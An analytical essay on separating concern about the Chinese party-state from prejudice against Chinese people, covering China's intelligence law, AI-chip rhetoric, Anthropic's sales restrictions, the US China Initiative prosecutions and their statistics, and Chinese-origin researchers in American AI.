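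Defenders of the law say that foreigners misread it. Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued in a newspaper essay that Article 7 obliges citizens to support intelligence work but does not authorise pre-emptive spying. The Diplomat (2019) replied that he might have persuaded readers of the opposite. The Financial Times reported that Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, also conceded the duty but said that China "asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" when abroad. In its defence, Huawei commissioned a 37-page legal opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned the opinion's independence because the firm's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. Huawei's Polish office had also promoted a review by the London firm Clifford Chance as an independent legal opinion, although the review stated that it was not an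 opinion on Chinese law.

Samantha Hoffman and Elsa Kania disagreed in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, arguing that the duty binds Chinese citizens and companies "regardless of geographic boundaries". Their reading of the text is stronger. Gu and Zhang both admit that the duty exists, and Zhang described what China asks of its companies but did not describe any limit on what its intelligence agencies may ask.

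But a legal duty is evidence of what the party-state may demand, not of what any citizen has done. In 2012, a congressional investigation of Huawei and its competitor ZTE concluded that both firms would apparently have to cooperate with a malicious request from Beijing, but it did not establish that any breach had happened.

The group that the law supposedly binds also grows as people retell what the law says. The US counter-intelligence centre warned only that Chinese laws "may" compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist (NCSC 2023). A Canadian member of parliament said that the 2017 law compels "all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad" (transcript on openparliament.ca). This could be right if Hoffman and Kania are right, but the member also quoted Article 10, which covers the methods that intelligence agencies may use, not citizens' duties. The Cipher Brief's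 opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) then said that cooperation was required of "all Chinese everywhere".

Read literally, that last phrase wrongly includes Chinese Americans. Article 7 refers to citizens, and under China's nationality law a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and takes another nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality. A naturalised American therefore has no obligation to Chinese intelligence under Article 7. The Cipher Brief also observed that countries targeted by Chinese espionage had responded to the law by scrutinising all Chinese citizens and companies. Loose paraphrases of the law can only have widened that scrutiny.

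### Sourbut's question

AI safety advocates can use the country's name just as loosely. In August 2023 Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, emailed the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, about its newsletter, and then published the email. He liked the newsletter in general but objected to an item on computer chips, asking who "China" was in the sentence "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access". The editors had given three examples of these efforts: smuggling, buying chips just under the legal performance limit, and investment in a Chinese chip industry.

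No single actor did all three things. Rewritten for each possible actor, the sentence becomes several:

- The Chinese government has put public money into a domestic chip industry.
- Chinese internet companies have lawfully bought chips that Nvidia designed to fall just under the limit.
- Some university laboratories in China have bought restricted chips from dealers.
- Traders in several countries have smuggled restricted chips to buyers in China.

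None of these sentences is about people of Chinese descent abroad as a group. The original also put a lawful purchase next to a crime, as if the same party were responsible for both. Sourbut offered another reading, in which the Chinese government allowed or encouraged the private buying because it expected to seize the benefits eventually. Many hawks may have this in mind, but it is a theory about the government's intentions, and a writer who relies on it should state and defend it.

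Sourbut had a similar complaint about the newsletter's claim that "the US and China" had been competing for chips for years. He wrote that the competition was mostly between companies, and that Google cares far more about Microsoft's supply of chips than about Alibaba's. In his view, much depends on how quickly and completely either government could take over the AI talent, models and computing power inside its borders and use them destructively. People have very different hunches about this, and little data. He feared that language like the newsletter's encourages us-versus-them thinking and makes people overlook outcomes that would be good for both countries, but he did not call the newsletter racist.

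One reader agreed that the habit does more damage when the country is China. Americans know that US policy comes out of disputes between agencies and parties, but they seldom know about similar disputes in Beijing. The same reader thought that Sourbut had gone too far in writing that nations were plainly not "meaningful players" in AI. Governments steer AI through chip export controls and subsidies. The American military and space programme were the chip industry's main early customers, and Taiwan's government invited Morris Chang to found TSMC, now the leading maker of advanced chips, and supplied about half of its starting capital. Sourbut replied that he had meant the narrower claim that governments had used blunt economic tools but had barely influenced the course of AI development itself. Another reader pointed out that companies pay taxes, hire people and obey regulators mostly at home,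 so a country gains from their success even if it never nationalises them.

The replies are right about chips, and Sourbut's description of governments as passive has become much less accurate since the White House made AI dominance official policy in 2025. But the replies don't justify the newsletter's sentence. If a government steers AI by subsidising chip factories, a writer can say so directly.

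### Four tests

Four questions help separate concern about the Chinese state from hostility to Chinese people. The first, Sourbut's, is whether the speaker names the actor. "The Ministry of State Security recruited him" is a claim someone can check. "The Chinese recruited him" is vaguer, and some listeners will hear it as an accusation against a people. People often use country names as shorthand, so failing to name the actor is a reason to ask what the speaker meant, but not yet a reason to accuse them of xenophobia.

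When a claim or rule affects a particular person, one test is whether it is based on evidence about that person, such as an undisclosed contract with a Chinese military university. A birthplace isn't evidence of this kind, and suspecting someone because of their ancestry or national origin instead is profiling.

One test is whether the same rule would apply to nationals of another state with a similar record, such as Russia rather than Canada. Unequal treatment can also have a good reason. American companies also receive secret demands from intelligence agencies, but, as Tanner noted, many have challenged those demands in federal court, whereas China's law does not specify how a company could sue.

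A final test is whether a claim rests on the Chinese state's conduct, as shown in police records, budgets and statutes, or on Chinese culture. Craig Smith's appeal to Confucian docility rested on culture, so no change of policy in Beijing could have answered it.

A rule can pass all four tests and still be foolish, because the tests screen for prejudice in what people say and do, not for whether a policy works.

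### Hard cases

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled from countries where it does not sell its products, wherever those companies operate. The rule covers any firm more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. Anthropic argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that this is hard for them to resist regardless of "the personal preferences of the individuals at those companies". It also feared that they would use its models to train competing ones.

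Anthropic's ban on majority Chinese-owned companies does well on most of the tests. Anthropic named a type of company, gave a legal reason, and explicitly did not blame the employees. A Chinese American who owns a software firm in Ohio can still use Anthropic's models. The rule also covers firms with majority owners in Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. But Anthropic needs no evidence about the individual firm, so a Chinese-owned translation agency in Berlin loses access even if nothing links it to Chinese intelligence. Anthropic also doesn't treat all authoritarian states alike, since it serves customers in the United Arab Emirates and in Vietnam, another one-party communist state. The list follows American foreign policy more closely than the principle Anthropic gave. That is a fair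 criticism, but it also counts against a racial explanation, because a company worried about Asians would be unlikely to exempt the Vietnamese. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rule, since it says it wants to stop these companies from competing with American and allied ones.

US AI developers have accused Chinese companies of copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill its models. OpenAI and Anthropic named particular companies and described particular conduct, so their claims are not xenophobic in themselves. The claims are weaker, though, because the accusers hold most of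 the evidence and compete with the accused.

The accusation that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models raises a more awkward question about equal treatment. Authors and newspapers have sued American labs for training on their work without permission, and someone who calls only the Chinese practice theft needs to explain the difference. The use of fake accounts might be one difference. The accusation turns into the old trope when someone concludes that DeepSeek copied because Chinese engineers just copy. Even if DeepSeek did distil OpenAI's models, that would not explain its own published engineering.

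Vetting staff by country is the hardest case, because it affects individuals directly. An AI lab that ran extra checks on every applicant born in China, with no evidence about any of them, would check a dissident who fled Beijing but not a spy born in Toronto. A rule based on present citizenship is narrower. American export rules already work roughly this way. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, whether the country is China or Russia. Naturalised citizens and permanent residents are exempt. American law also generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with an exception for jobs that require a security clearance.

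Defenders of stricter vetting make the serious argument that the party-state can threaten a researcher's parents. This argument concerns the conduct of Chinese police and applies only to people with family within their reach. A lab could therefore ask every applicant about close relatives and financial ties in any of several listed countries, as American investigators do for security clearances. Chinese-born applicants would still answer yes more often. Critics could call this indirect profiling, and they would have a point if a yes led to rejection. If the lab instead discussed with the applicant what to do if police contacted their family, it would be protecting the applicant as well as itself.

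### The state's victims

The danger to relatives is real, and so are the other abuses that critics of the party-state cite. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, used to collect data on residents, most of them Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app flagged people for investigation if they used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or left by the back door. In August 2022 the UN human rights office found that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims there might amount to crimes against humanity. Explanations that blame Chinese culture don't fit well with the Associated Press's September 2025 report, based on internal documents, that American technology companies had helped to build the surveillance system.

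The party-state also puts pressure on people abroad. In July 2023 the Hong Kong police offered HK$1 million each for information leading to the arrest of eight exiled activists. In 2024 Amnesty researchers interviewed 32 students from mainland China and Hong Kong at universities in Europe and North America, and almost a third said Chinese officials had harassed their families because of what they did overseas. The students were not a random sample, so the share can't be applied to Chinese students generally, but the interviews show that the pressure reaches ordinary students.

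Most of these victims are or were Chinese citizens, and the same is true of the people endangered by the intelligence law. Amnesty International urged China to withdraw the draft and warned of arbitrary detention and torture, while Tanner worried most about the Chinese colleagues of foreign businesspeople. Later secrecy rules added to the danger by introducing a category of "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but whose leak might have "harmful effects". NKK's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a Swedish brief on the law, criticised this category as another source of vagueness.

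Suspicion of everyone with a Chinese passport falls on many of the people whom the party-state threatens. It also harms counter-intelligence, because a student whose parents Chinese police have visited is a valuable witness, but she is unlikely to call the FBI if she expects to become a suspect.

### Racism as an excuse

Dismissing evidence like this as racism is equally a mistake, and Chinese officials and state media have sometimes encouraged it. In February 2020 the Wall Street Journal ran an opinion column about China's economy and the coronavirus under a headline that called the country "the real sick man of Asia", echoing a nineteenth-century insult. Chinese state media called the headline racist, and the foreign ministry expelled three of the Journal's reporters, none of whom was involved in the column. One of them, Josh Chin, had done prize-winning work on surveillance in Xinjiang.

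The complaint about the headline was reasonable, and dozens of the Journal's own staff asked for it to be changed the day after the ministry announced the expulsions. But the complaint didn't affect whether Chin's reporting was true, and the expulsions made such reporting harder. A critic who sincerely objects to racist language can still address the evidence, which someone using a charge of racism as an excuse never does.

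The party-state also treats government and people as one, as McInerney accuses American hawks of doing. Chinese diplomats regularly complain that a foreign government has "hurt the feelings of the Chinese people" by criticising the Party or meeting the Dalai Lama. Someone who calls every criticism of the Party anti-Chinese accepts its claim to speak for all Chinese people, a claim many Uyghurs and Hong Kong exiles would reject.

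### McInerney's recommendations

In her 2021 essay for the AI Now Institute, *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, Kerry McInerney called worries about the Chinese government's use of AI for surveillance and repression "urgent and necessary". She asked how people can criticise the government's "racist and genocidal policies" without treating state, people and civilisation as one. She was writing for scholars and campaigners, but journalists can also make this distinction by naming the ministry or company responsible and quoting Chinese people who oppose it.

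She also recommended looking beyond the arms race at other nationalist uses of AI, such as border policing. A newspaper could do this by examining the surveillance of migrants in Arizona as well as that of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, without claiming that the two are equally bad.

Her remaining advice is to study AI nationalism as part of a much longer history of racism. To follow it, policymakers would need to do more than word things carefully. An official drafting visa rules for Chinese students, for example, would need to know about the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 and be able to say which facts about the applicants, apart from where they come from, make the new rule different.

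## What did the China Initiative do, and was it racial profiling?

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022. Critics have often called it racial profiling, but they can mean different things by this. Some accuse officials of setting out to punish Chinese people. Others say that investigators picked suspects by Chinese ancestry or by ordinary contacts with China. Others mean that the programme hurt people of Chinese descent more than anyone else. A prosecutor can search for suspects by surname even without ill will towards Chinese people, and a search that ignores surnames can still fall mostly on Chinese researchers.

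### From trade secrets to grant forms

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the programme on 1 November 2018, saying that Chinese economic espionage was increasing rapidly and that "enough is enough" (quoted in the law professor Margaret Lewis's *Criminalizing China*). The programme created no new crimes. Officials in Washington and a group of US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts, set priorities for the FBI and for prosecutors around the country. They wanted more cases about stolen trade secrets, hacking and economic espionage, and a strategy for "nontraditional collectors" in laboratories and universities. FBI Director Wray had warned the Senate in February 2018 that China was using professors, scientists and students as such collectors.

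In February 2020 Wray counted about a thousand investigations into attempted theft of American technology. In June he put the number at more than 2,000, which Lewis calls a marked increase. But the June figure included every active investigation that led back to the Chinese government, so some of the increase may come from counting a broader category of cases.

The main law against this kind of theft, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, created two crimes. One is stealing a trade secret for the benefit of anyone but its owner. The other, economic espionage, is stealing one to benefit a foreign government or its agents, and it carries heavier penalties. Universities are unlikely settings for either crime, because scientists build their careers by publishing what they find. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, by the lawyer Andrew Kim (2021), found that only 3 per cent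 of the cases brought under the Act from 1996 to 2020 alleged theft from academic or government research institutions.

In the academic cases, prosecutors therefore relied mostly on paperwork. Scientists who apply for federal grants generally have to list their other jobs and funding. If a scientist left out a contract with a Chinese university, prosecutors could charge them with making a false statement, and prosecutors argued that accepting the grant money afterwards was wire fraud. They focused particularly on "talent programmes" such as Thousand Talents, through which China pays scientists based abroad to do research or set up laboratories there. Scientists could legally join these programmes, but hiding their participation from a funder could be a crime.

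The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, also inquired about hundreds of professors, most of them Chinese American. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney for Massachusetts and a member of the China Initiative's steering committee, approved of the effect of the NIH's letters. "You want a little bit of fear out there," he said, to make people aware of the size of the problem.

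Reporters at MIT Technology Review built a database of the programme's cases in 2021 and found that only about a quarter included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About half of the new cases in 2020 concerned "research integrity", mostly undisclosed foreign ties. In the William & Mary Law Review, Rowe (2023) found that prosecutors had charged none of the professors with economic espionage, although people had labelled them spies.

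### Four professors

Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, was the first professor to face charges, in August 2019. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a post at Fuzhou University from his employer and from federal funders. In April 2022 a jury convicted him of three counts of wire fraud and one false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions that September, because the agencies had received the research they paid for, and later sentenced him to time served. In July 2024 an appeals court overturned the remaining conviction. It found no evidence that Tao's omission could have affected any funding decision.

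Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was born in China and is a Canadian citizen. In February 2020 prosecutors charged him with hiding a part-time post in Beijing from NASA, which American law bars from funding joint work with China. At the trial, according to the Knoxville News Sentinel, an FBI agent admitted giving false information that linked Hu to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree on a verdict. In September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on every count, finding no evidence that he intended to defraud NASA.

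Gang Chen is a Chinese-born American citizen and a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Prosecutors charged him with grant fraud in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later, as the law firm Skadden noted in *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement* (2022). MIT had said that the largest Chinese payment in the case was a grant to the university, not to Chen. Energy Department officials had told prosecutors that the department's rules at the time did not require Chen to disclose the ties he was accused of hiding. "I know I will never be the same Gang Chen again," he said, according to Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump's Troubled 'China Initiative' After Failures, Criticism* (2022).

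Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, is not of Chinese descent. Wuhan University of Technology had promised him up to $50,000 a month under a Thousand Talents contract. He denied his involvement to federal investigators and did not declare a Chinese bank account or the income he received. A jury convicted him on all six counts in December 2021. In April 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of house arrest and a $50,000 fine. Prosecutors never accused him of stealing anything, although The China Project's *TikTok is the focus of U.S. lawmakers* called the prosecution "a case of economic espionage".

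The Lieber case shows that prosecutors did not charge only people of Chinese descent. The evidence against him was also much stronger than against the other three, since he had lied directly to investigators and hidden income. It would be unequal treatment if prosecutors took white professors to court only when the evidence was that strong but took Chinese-born ones to court over ambiguous forms, though one white defendant is too few to tell whether that happened. Colleagues also reacted differently to the two Massachusetts cases. The Wire China contrasted the immediate outrage at MIT over Chen's arrest with the reaction to Lieber's.

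The academic cases did not generally fail. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to lying about Chinese funding in connection with NIH grants and received 37 months in prison in 2021. Rowe wrote that almost all of the professors had been convicted. This is an overstatement, given the outcomes for Hu and Chen, and it predates Tao's successful appeal, but it usefully corrects accounts that mention only the failed cases.

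### What the share of Chinese defendants can show

MIT Technology Review's database is the fullest public record of the programme. Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao started from the Justice Department's list and added court records and interviews. They found 77 cases, in which 148 people were charged. Of those, 130 (88 per cent) were of Chinese heritage. The reporters counted Chinese citizens, Chinese Americans, and people from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese communities in South-East Asia in this group. The department had no official definition of a China Initiative case. Two days after the reporters asked for comment, it deleted 39 defendants from its website.

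The 88 per cent figure should be compared with the base rate, which is the share of Chinese-heritage people among everyone who committed the offences. Their share of the American population, about 1.5 per cent, is the wrong comparison because most Americans never get the chance to hide a contract with a Chinese university. Suppose 1,000 researchers in America had hidden such contracts and 880 of them were of Chinese descent, because Chinese universities mostly recruit people who grew up in China. An investigator who caught a random tenth of the 1,000 would charge about 88 people of Chinese descent and 12 others without considering ancestry. An investigator who mainly checked Chinese surnames could end up with the same figures. Nobody knows how many people of each background hid contracts, so the 88 per cent figure does not show whether the FBI chose whom to investigate by ancestry.

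Base rates also limit what defenders of the programme can claim. The Cato Institute (2021) counted the spies whom authorities identified between 1990 and 2019, including people convicted of related offences such as illegal arms exports. Of these, 184 (12.4 per cent) were born in China, or about six a year. If the United States had an average of 1.5 million China-born residents over this period, about one in 250,000 of them was identified as a spy each year. The rate for native-born Americans was far lower, at one in 13.1 million, but an investigator who suspected someone merely for being born in China would almost always be wrong. The Cato figures also depend on where investigators looked.

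### Why pending cases distort the conviction rate

By late 2021, prosecutors had convicted 40 of the 148 people in the database, or 27 per cent. The Brennan Center's *National Security & Profiling of Asian Americans* (2023) cites the figure as a sign of failure, stating that "only" 40 had pleaded guilty or been found guilty. This counts every pending case as a failed prosecution. If, for example, 80 of the 148 cases were still open, the conviction rate among the closed cases would be 40 out of 68, or 59 per cent. Some cases may stay open for ever because the defendants are hackers or officials in China whom American police cannot arrest.

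Leaving out the open cases creates a different bias. *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) covers 419 defendants, 35 of them companies, charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to mid-2021. Among the 99 Chinese-named defendants whose cases had closed, 30, or 30.3 per cent, had their charges dismissed by a court or rejected by a jury. Among the other defendants with closed cases, it was 39 of 215, or 18.1 per cent. Those figures exclude 33 fugitives, 24 of them Chinese. Counting all the fugitives as guilty would lower the rates to 24.4 and 17.4 per cent and shrink the gap from twelve percentage points to seven.

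Fang and Li warn against assuming that fugitives are guilty, because a defendant who expects unfair treatment has a reason not to return. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, stayed in China after her indictment in 2008. She returned for trial in 2013 after South Korean border officials detained her, and a jury acquitted her on all counts.

### Andrew Kim's studies

Kim wanted to know whether the well-known wrongful accusations were isolated mistakes. In one case, armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, in 2015 for allegedly emailing plans of a secret device to China. The plans turned out to show a different device that was already public, and prosecutors dropped the case. Kim's first study, *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), covered 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. His 2021 study with the Committee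 of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, extended this to 276 defendants charged between 1996 and 2020.

Court files do not usually record race, so Kim used defendants' names. He counted people as possibly innocent if a jury acquitted them, if prosecutors dropped all charges, or if the only conviction was for a false statement or a similar offence that arose from the investigation. He left out pending cases. The 2021 study found these differences:

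| | Western names | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly innocent | 11% | 25% |
| Denied bail | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| Average prison sentence after conviction | 12 months | 27 months |
| Justice Department issued a press release | 51% | 83% |

Among all Asian defendants, 26 per cent were possibly innocent. The share of defendants of Chinese descent also rose, from 16 per cent before 2009 to more than half afterwards. This change came under President Obama, nine years before the China Initiative. Only 52 of the 276 defendants faced charges under President Trump, and prosecutors used a different law against most professors than the one Kim studied. His results are evidence about how federal prosecutors treated Chinese defendants over a quarter of a century, rather than about the China Initiative.

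Kim acknowledged most of the weaknesses in his evidence. Prosecutors can drop charges against a guilty person, for example because a judge excludes key evidence. He could not control for the value of the stolen secrets, which might explain some of the longer sentences. In the 2018 study he accepted that Chinese Americans might have committed more espionage after 2009, or that the department might have had legitimate reasons to concentrate on China. Yet in his summary he wrote that Asian defendants were more than twice as likely "to be falsely accused". His figures support only the more careful phrase he uses elsewhere, "possibly falsely accused".

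Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, objected to Kim's method and argued that the important variable was nationality, not ethnicity. Kim presumed that defendants were American citizens unless an indictment or press release said otherwise, and so classed 51 per cent of those of Chinese descent as citizens. Fang and Li checked a wider range of court papers and put the figure at 36 per cent, in a somewhat different sample. Kim found that almost one in three Chinese Americans charged under the Act may have been innocent, but some of the people he counted as Chinese Americans could have been Chinese nationals.

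### A test for prejudice

Fang and Li tried to avoid the base rate problem by comparing the outcomes of cases prosecutors brought. If prosecutors accept weaker evidence against Chinese suspects, a larger share of those cases should fail in court, even if Chinese people committed most of the thefts. The economist Gary Becker devised this approach, known as an outcome test.

Average conviction rates include the easy cases, so they can differ between groups without any prejudice. If prosecutors require the same evidence to charge anyone, but more of the Western defendants happen to have confessed, Western defendants will have a higher conviction rate. Fang and Li therefore used a model in which a prosecutor gains 1 from each conviction and loses *t*, between 0 and 1, for each prosecution. Charging someone is worthwhile only if the chance of conviction is at least *t*. They define a prosecutor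 as prejudiced if *t* is lower for Chinese suspects. Would-be spies in the model respond to the risk of prosecution, so each group's conviction rate settles at exactly its *t*. A lower conviction rate for Chinese defendants then means that prosecutors required a lower chance of conviction before charging them.

The higher dismissal rate for Chinese defendants would count as prejudice in this model. The economists found a similar gap when they looked only at borderline cases and when they compared Chinese Americans with other American citizens. Outcomes for Chinese Americans and Chinese nationals did not differ significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nationality explains the weak cases. This finding doesn't contradict Mulvenon on who commits the thefts, since a case can be weak whoever the real thieves are.

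But the model makes the questionable assumption that every conviction is worth the same to the prosecutor. A prosecutor who thought that theft for China did more damage than theft for a rival company in Ohio would rationally accept weaker evidence in China cases, and under the test this would count as prejudice against Chinese people. The study had also not been peer reviewed when it came out. Its results are good evidence that prosecutors brought weaker cases against Chinese defendants, but less good evidence of their reasons for doing so.

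### The chilling effect

Prosecutions can have a chilling effect, in which people who are never investigated give up lawful work, grants or contacts because they fear they will be. By June 2020, according to Science magazine, 54 scientists had lost their jobs as a result of the NIH inquiries, so researchers had reason to fear an investigation even if they did not expect to be prosecuted.

From May to July 2021, researchers at the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100 surveyed scientists at 83 leading American universities. They invited every scientist with a Chinese name and a random sample of the others. Of the 1,949 people who took part, 658 identified as Chinese, 782 did not, and 509 gave no ethnicity. Lee and Li's *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* reports that 42.2 per cent of the Chinese scientists felt racially profiled by the US government, compared with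 8.6 per cent of the non-Chinese scientists. Half of the Chinese scientists felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 11.7 per cent of the non-Chinese scientists.

Among scientists with recent research ties to China, 40.6 per cent of the Chinese group had cut back communication with their collaborators there, compared with 12.8 per cent of the non-Chinese group. Of the Chinese scientists who had ended or suspended a collaboration, 78.5 per cent said they wanted to distance themselves because of the China Initiative. Among Chinese scientists who were not American citizens, 42.1 per cent said that the programme or FBI investigations had affected their plans to stay in the United States. A mathematics professor who no longer accepted visiting scholars from China said, "Who knows what will happen?"

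Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and three colleagues published a second survey in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin faculty members between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89 per cent of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

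Scientists chose whether to answer these surveys, and angry or frightened scientists had more reason to do so. This self-selection probably raised the percentages, though some of the most frightened may have stayed silent for fear that officials would read their answers. The Arizona survey also included non-Chinese scientists, which allows a comparison. Self-selection could still have widened the gap if worry did more to prompt replies from Chinese scientists than from the others, but the effect would have to be very strong to produce a gap of 42% to 9%. The surveys measure whether scientists felt profiled, so they are better evidence of harm than of what investigators did.

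Xie and his colleagues also tracked departures, which they could do without relying on anyone to fill in a form. They used the addresses on scientific papers to find scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States and later published from another country. About 900 left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share going to China rose from 48 to 67 per cent over the same years. Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarising the research, reported that departures rose by 75 per cent after the launch of the China Initiative.

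Some of this increase would have happened anyway. The number of Chinese-born scientists in America had grown, Chinese universities had more money to offer, and departures were rising before 2018. The pandemic makes the last two years particularly hard to interpret. Closed laboratories, visa problems and attacks on Asian Americans gave people reasons to leave, but China's nearly closed borders made it harder to move there. In the Arizona survey, 38.8 per cent of the scientists who had ended collaborations cited travel bans or visa problems, many of which had nothing to do with the Justice Department.

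*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (2022), by Ruixue Jia and colleagues, avoids much of this difficulty by comparing American life scientists who had worked with partners in China with others who had worked with partners in other foreign countries. The pandemic disrupted both groups, but the output of those with partners in China fell behind after the NIH began its inquiries in 2018. This is better evidence than a count of departures that government scrutiny damaged research, although the scrutiny came from a funding agency rather than prosecutors.

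### The Justice Department's review

On 23 February 2022 Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, announced the end of the programme. In *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen 2022), he said he believed "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions. But he conceded that grouping cases under one country's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to China cases or viewed people with ties to China differently. He also said the loss of trust could harm national security by alienating the communities that the Chinese government targets.

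Olsen changed how the department would handle academic cases. His division in Washington would supervise them, and prosecutors would weigh whether the researcher had intended to deceive, whether the omission mattered to the funder, and whether it had any connection to national or economic security. The Hu and Tao prosecutions failed on these points. Researchers who voluntarily corrected old forms would be less likely to face charges. Olsen nevertheless stood behind the cases still in court (Michigan Public, 2022), which included Tao's.

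His denial of bias should not carry much weight either way. He described the review as a forward-looking assessment of whether the programme still suited the department's needs, and his speech gave no figures on whom the FBI had investigated or why. Some politicians have since tried to revive the programme.

Olsen also gave examples of real theft, from semiconductor technology to seeds developed for pharmaceutical use. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) includes one of the longest-running cases, that of former Boeing engineer Dongfan Chung. Prosecutors said he had acted on Chinese orders since at least 1979, and a judge sentenced him to more than 15 years in prison. In November 2021, while the China Initiative was running, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet engine technology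 from GE Aviation.

*From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the Chinese campaign combines hacking, theft by employees and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. ITIF also calls the movement of talent a legitimate and even beneficial part of innovation. Disclosure rules can help separate legitimate collaboration from the disguised kind, because a funder needs to know who else is paying a scientist and what they expect in return. But Chung and Xu were after company secrets, and while their convictions justify a strong effort against that kind of theft, they do little to justify treating a professor's incomplete form as a national security crime.

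### Intent, method or effect

The evidence for racist intent is weak. Prosecutors convicted Lieber, they had real thefts to pursue, and no known internal document shows a plan to punish people for being Chinese. Lelling's wish for "a little bit of fear" was reckless, but he was talking about researchers' awareness of the problem, not making Chinese people suffer.

There is more evidence about how investigators chose whom to examine. The programme was defined by country, and investigators looked for links to Chinese universities and talent programmes. They could fairly ask about a secret contract, because signing one is something a person has done. But ordinary ties, such as former classmates and joint papers, are far more common among people who grew up in China, so a search for them will find Chinese-born scientists whether or not they have done anything wrong. Lelling came close to treating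 ancestry as the criterion. In a 2020 interview with Science, he said that "a lot of our targets are going to be Han Chinese" and that, if France were the threat, prosecutors would be looking for Frenchmen. Han Chinese are an ethnic group, and millions of them are not citizens of China. Lelling could have been predicting who would turn out to be guilty, or describing how investigators made their selection.

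The claim of unequal effect has the best support. Kim's figures and Fang and Li's both point to weaker cases against Chinese defendants under the Economic Espionage Act, and in the Arizona survey Chinese scientists were several times as likely as their colleagues to be afraid. Profiling in the strict sense is different from unequal effect, because it means suspecting people for their ancestry or national origin. The evidence makes it likely that some investigations involved profiling in this sense, but doesn't show that it was the programme's general practice. To find out whether it was, researchers would need the FBI's records of the people it investigated but never charged, including what first drew its attention to each of them. The FBI had not answered a freedom of information request from civil rights groups for its China Initiative records when Lee and Li published their survey.

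## Are Chinese-origin AI researchers under suspicion now, and does race rhetoric add to it?

None of the professors in the China Initiative's best-known cases worked on AI, and the Justice Department closed the programme nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, fear of losing an AI race to China has grown, and the field relies heavily on researchers from China. If race rhetoric makes Americans suspicious of Chinese-origin researchers, the effect should be easiest to find in AI research.

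### Where American AI gets its researchers

The standard figures on where AI researchers come from are in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* and its predecessor, both by the now-closed think tank MacroPolo. MacroPolo sampled papers accepted at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and used the place where each author took a first degree as a rough guide to origin. In 2019, 27 per cent of the authors at American institutions had graduated from Chinese universities and 31 per cent from American ones, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). By 2022 the shares were 38 and 37 per cent, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* applied the same method to 600 papers from the December 2025 conference and put the share of Chinese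 universities' graduates at American institutions at roughly 35 per cent.

These counts miss Chinese-origin researchers who went to college in America, so the true share is probably higher. Conference papers are also a poor guide to companies that publish little. But when Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, seven of the 11 researchers he named had been born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

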